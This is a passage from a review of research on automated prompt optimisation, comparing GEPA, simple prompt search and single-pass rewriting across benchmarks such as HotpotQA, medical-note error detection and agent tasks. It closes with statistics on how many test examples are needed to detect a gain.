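GEPA's largest gain was on HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that need facts from two documents. GPT-4.1 Mini's score rose from 38.0% to 69.0%, about two-fifths of its total gain over the six benchmarks. The question-answering system searches twice, and the starting prompt for the second search was just "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." It didn't include an instruction to look for documents the first search had missed. GEPA's prompt includes detailed instructions to do this. The loop therefore added an important missing instruction, though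 a person who knew the system could probably have written it.

A gain reported in medicine is harder to attribute to a bare starting prompt. *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill, 2026) tested whether models could tell if a note contained a medical error, such as a wrong diagnosis. GEPA used 2,189 exam-style notes to rewrite the prompt and another 574 to compare versions. Starting from the benchmark's own prompt, it raised GPT-5's accuracy on 925 test notes from 66.9% to 78.5%. Two doctors had scored 79.6% and 71.6%. About a third of the test notes were real hospital notes, a kind not used during optimisation, and accuracy on those rose from 57.6% to 72.9%.

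The feedback in this experiment was unusually detailed, since it included the wrong sentence and its correction. Qwen3 32B also improved, from 57.8% to 69.0%. The two smallest Qwen3 models stayed close to 50%, about what guessing would achieve.

*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) used GEPA to rewrite two prompts that already ran to 1,069 words. The prompts were for a GPT-5.4 agent that wrote reports with citations. Correct answers were scored by how well their sources supported them, and wrong answers scored zero. On 500 tasks about topics not used in the optimisation, the average score rose from 0.702 to 0.781. Over three optimisation runs, the average gain was 0.107.

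Nearly half the words in the winning prompt were answers to training questions. Those answers didn't raise the score even on the training questions themselves, so the gain must have come from the rest of the prompt. Lumer and colleagues got most of the same gain from a short recipe they wrote by hand, based on what GEPA had found. When the rewriter received a single score instead of separate comments on each aspect of the citations, its prompts did worse on new topics than the original prompts.

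### Audits that found little or no gain

In *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran six optimisers three times on each of four tasks, using Claude Haiku and 20 training questions. Of the 72 final prompts, 49% scored below the unoptimised prompt. The share was higher with Amazon's Nova Lite.

The coin-flip figure combines tasks with very different results. On one task, all six methods beat the unoptimised prompt, by up to 6.8 points. If every run on that task succeeded, about two-thirds of the runs on the other three tasks must have scored below the unoptimised prompt. Zhang and colleagues conclude that optimisation helps only when a task rewards a form of output that the model can produce but doesn't use by default.

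One proposed test of whether optimisation is worthwhile is to try 10 to 20 candidate prompts and run a full optimisation only if the best one beats the current prompt by more than 2 points. The test takes about ten minutes and costs about $5. The idea is sensible, but luck can easily produce a 2-point lead. With fewer than 390 test examples and the same random variation as in the earlier calculations (v = 0.05), the best of 16 equally good prompts will appear more than 2 points better on average.

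*Compile as Hypothesis* (Yang and Li, 2026) reports no statistically significant gain from four kinds of optimiser on strong reasoning models. On a financial-analysis task with Qwen3.8-flash, GEPA's prompt scored 0.2 points above the original, but repeated tests of the same prompt could differ by 0.7 points. One of the paper's own methods, which began by adding rules based on a profile of the model, reduced the score on this task from about 67 to 13 or 14 in three of five runs.

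Yang and Li attribute these results to the kind of error that remains. They argue that a better prompt can correct misread instructions and wrong formats, but can't supply knowledge the model lacks or make room for an answer that a length limit cuts off. When they limited answers to 150 tokens, every optimiser scored about 15%. On expert-level science questions, GEPA tried 28 rewrites and accepted none.

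The explanation is useful, but the evidence doesn't support such a broad claim about strong models. The main comparisons used five examples for development, eight for selection and 20 for the final test. Retesting a prompt on the same 20 examples shows how much the model's answers vary, but not how much the result would change with 20 different examples.

GEPA also raised the score of GPT-6, the strongest model in the study, by 14 points on the financial task, from 70.4 to 84.4. Part of the new prompt copied the scoring rules, and removing that part lowered the score by 3.5 points. Yang and Li attribute the other 10.5 points to clearer instructions about accounting terms and the order of calculations. They accept that this result limits their conclusion to particular optimisers and models.

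### Simpler searches and single passes

Even when a gain is real, the critique may contribute little to it. *Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) compared GEPA with a search that has no critic and never edits a prompt. Like APE, this search has a model write new prompts from a few training examples and keeps the one with the best selection score.

With GPT-4.1 Mini on the same six benchmarks that Agrawal and colleagues used, the simple search and GEPA both averaged 61.1%, up from 50.2%. The simple search used 1,761 runs per benchmark on average and cost $7.70, compared with 3,936 runs and $11.34 for GEPA. The table shows where each did better.

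| Benchmark | Starting prompt | Simple search | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need two documents) | 36.1 | 59.0 | 65.0 |
| HoVer (checking claims against several documents) | 40.3 | 54.7 | 49.7 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 48.1 | 51.5 | 49.8 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8 | 94.1 | 90.1 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 40.0 | 48.0 | 48.0 |
| LiveBench mathematics | 55.8 | 59.5 | 64.2 |

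The exact tie depends on a choice Chen made during the study. The simple search first scored only 45.7% on HoVer, so Chen gave it about as many runs as GEPA. With that first score, its average would have been 59.6%. Each score also comes from a single run. Still, most of GEPA's improvement was possible without any critique, and GEPA's clearest advantage was on tasks with several steps of search or reasoning.

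The simple search also avoids several of the problems this report describes. Every candidate is written from scratch, so a bad edit can't carry over to the next one and the search can't swing between opposite corrections. It can still select a prompt that scored well by luck. On IFBench, its winning prompt scored 96.7% on the selection set and 51.5% on the test.

The single pass that Singh and colleagues propose also omits the search. It uses the records of 35 to 50 earlier runs and has no test to decide whether to keep the new prompt. The coding agent writes small programs to count patterns across all the records, then reads the runs that look most informative. In one set of records, it found that 123 of 284 calls to a tool were exact duplicates. In another, it found that no run had used the payment tool, although some customers had lost phone service because of unpaid bills. A critic that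 sees a few failures at a time could easily miss that a step is absent from every run.

The next table shows accuracy for GPT-5.4 mini on four kinds of agent task. Its reasoning mode was off except in the last column, which shows the effect of turning it on without optimising the prompt.

| Tasks | Original prompt | Single pass | GEPA | GEPA with a separate selection set | Original prompt, reasoning on |
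|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household game | 56.7 | 83.3 | 74.0 | not tested | 71.3 |
| Retail customer service | 32.5 | 40.0 | 39.2 | 46.7 | 35.0 |
| Telecom customer service | 19.2 | 39.2 | 17.5 | 15.8 | 45.0 |
| Spreadsheets | 39.3 | 51.3 | 60.7 | 56.7 | 61.3 |

When every method could use only the existing tasks, the single pass gained an average of 16.6 points and GEPA gained 10.9. The results were much closer when the methods also had a separate selection set. GEPA led on retail and spreadsheets, and SkillOpt led on telecom with 44.2%. Singh and colleagues say in their abstract that the single pass stayed ahead on two of the four benchmarks in this setting, but their table shows it ahead only in the household game.

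GEPA's budget was also small, at 120 runs per benchmark, though doubling it on telecom produced the same prompt. Each benchmark had 40 to 50 test tasks, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

The single pass cost about $1.60 per prompt, compared with an average of $2.10 for GEPA and $36 for SkillOpt. It is hardly cheaper than a short GEPA run, but it can work where nobody can rerun the tasks, if records already exist. Turning on reasoning was a strong alternative on telecom and spreadsheets, although the spreadsheet figure comes from a different test setup. Reasoning made the model write roughly three to four and a half times as much text per task.

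### Why the results disagree

Results on HotpotQA depend heavily on the setup. GEPA gained 31 points in experiments by Agrawal and colleagues, but *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* found no gain with either DeepSeek V4 Flash or Qwen3.8-27B. The later study gave the models ten paragraphs that included the two they needed, so the prompt didn't need to explain how to search. The one-line starting prompt already scored about 82 with both models, and a longer prompt written by hand scored 2 points lower. With Qwen, GEPA returned the one-line prompt unchanged.

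On 250 mathematics problems in the same study, GEPA raised accuracy from 85.2% to 90.8% with DeepSeek and from 82.8% to 90.4% with Qwen. An audit of the DeepSeek answers showed that 18 had changed from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. In 12 of the 18, the model had originally used up its 4,096 tokens without giving a final answer. In the other six, it had found the right value but written it in a form that the scoring program rejected. The audit found no case in which GEPA's prompt corrected faulty mathematics.

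These gains still help a user who needs a complete answer in the right format. They also qualify Yang and Li's claim about length limits. A prompt can help when the model uses up the limit on unnecessary text, as DeepSeek did, but not when the limit is too low to fit the answer.

The next table compares the conditions under which GEPA ran. A semicolon separates results for different tasks or models.

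| Study | Task model | Starting prompt | Data or runs for optimisation | Final test | GEPA's gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrawal and colleagues | GPT-4.1 Mini | Simple | 1,839 to 7,051 runs | Six benchmarks | 12.2 |
| Myles and colleagues | GPT-5 | The benchmark's own | 2,763 notes | 925 notes | 11.6 |
| Lumer and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 1,069 words | 48 tasks | 500 tasks | 7.9 |
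| *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* | DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B | One line | 250 examples per benchmark | 500 HotpotQA questions; 250 mathematics problems | −0.6 and 0.0; 5.6 and 7.6 |
| Yang and Li | Qwen3.8-flash; GPT-6 | Structured | 13 examples | 20 examples | 0.2; 14.0 |
| Singh and colleagues | GPT-5.4 mini, reasoning off | The agent's own | 35 to 50 tasks | 40 to 50 tasks per benchmark | 10.9 |

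All six studies kept the final test examples out of the optimisation, so leaked test answers are unlikely to explain the disagreement. Model strength doesn't explain it either. GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 all improved, while the smallest Qwen3 models did not, perhaps because they couldn't follow the longer instructions or lacked the medical knowledge.

The starting prompt matters, but its length doesn't reliably predict how much a loop can add. A one-line prompt was enough for HotpotQA when the documents were already provided, while a 1,069-word prompt still left room for better citations. The gains came where the score depended on something the model could do but the prompt hadn't made clear enough, such as searching for the missing document or giving a complete answer.

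Budget and test size explain some of the remaining differences. Thirteen examples give a rewriter little to learn from, and a final test of 20 examples can miss a useful gain. But a large budget doesn't guarantee success. In the later study, GEPA used about 1,200 runs on HotpotQA with each model and found no prompt better than the starting one.

### Deciding whether to run a loop

A developer can put a ceiling on the possible gain by reading a sample of the current prompt's errors. If e is the share of all cases that the model gets wrong and s is the share of those errors that clearer instructions could fix, then

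gain ≤ e · s

Version 0 of the online shop's sorting prompt gets 32% of new messages wrong. Suppose half of these errors come from unclear rules about which category takes priority, and the other half are messages that even the shop's staff would disagree on how to file. Rewriting could then raise accuracy by at most 16 percentage points, and by less if it also made some correct answers wrong.

Either number can be small. Hu and Tang found that GEPA gained nothing on grade-school mathematics, where the model already got 95% right. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 solved only 11.6% of chess puzzles with a one-sentence prompt, so e was very large. But just 2.5% of its outputs were illegal moves, which better formatting instructions might fix. Most of the failures were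 legal moves that didn't solve the puzzle, and it is much less clear that instructions can teach a model to find better ones. Across eight models and six optimisers, Lesort and colleagues found that some scores rose, some didn't change and some fell.

The developer also needs enough unused examples to detect the gain. Let G be the true gain and d the share of cases on which exactly one of the two prompts is right. For an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% level, a test needs about

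n = 7.8 · (d − G²) / G²

examples. The next table assumes that the prompts differ on 20% of cases.

| True gain | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 3,900 |
| 5 points | 620 |
| 8 points | 240 |
| 10 points | 150 |

The shop's true gain was 8 points, so a test on its 200 new messages would have had a little under a three-in-four chance of detecting it. Fewer examples are enough when the prompts rarely produce different results. In the DeepSeek mathematics test, results differed on 8.8% of problems, and detecting a gain of 5.6 points required about 210 examples.

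If the test is too small to detect the expected gain, more cycles won't help, because the developer can't tell whether the final prompt is better. Collecting more labelled examples would be a better use of the time. If reading the errors reveals one missing instruction, the developer can add it by hand and test that single edit. A loop is more useful when the errors are many and varied, the feedback explains what went wrong, and there are plenty of labelled cases, as with the medical notes. Even then, a simple search or a single pass over old records is worth testing first on a selection set, because either may achieve most of the gain with less risk of accumulated damage.

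A loop should also test its old and new prompts at the same time. Yang and Li tested one unchanged prompt twice on the same science questions, 48 hours apart, and its score fell from 87% to 65%. They traced the fall to a temporary change in the provider's service. If a loop had tested its old prompt before such a change and its new one afterwards, the rewrite would have appeared to cause the drop.
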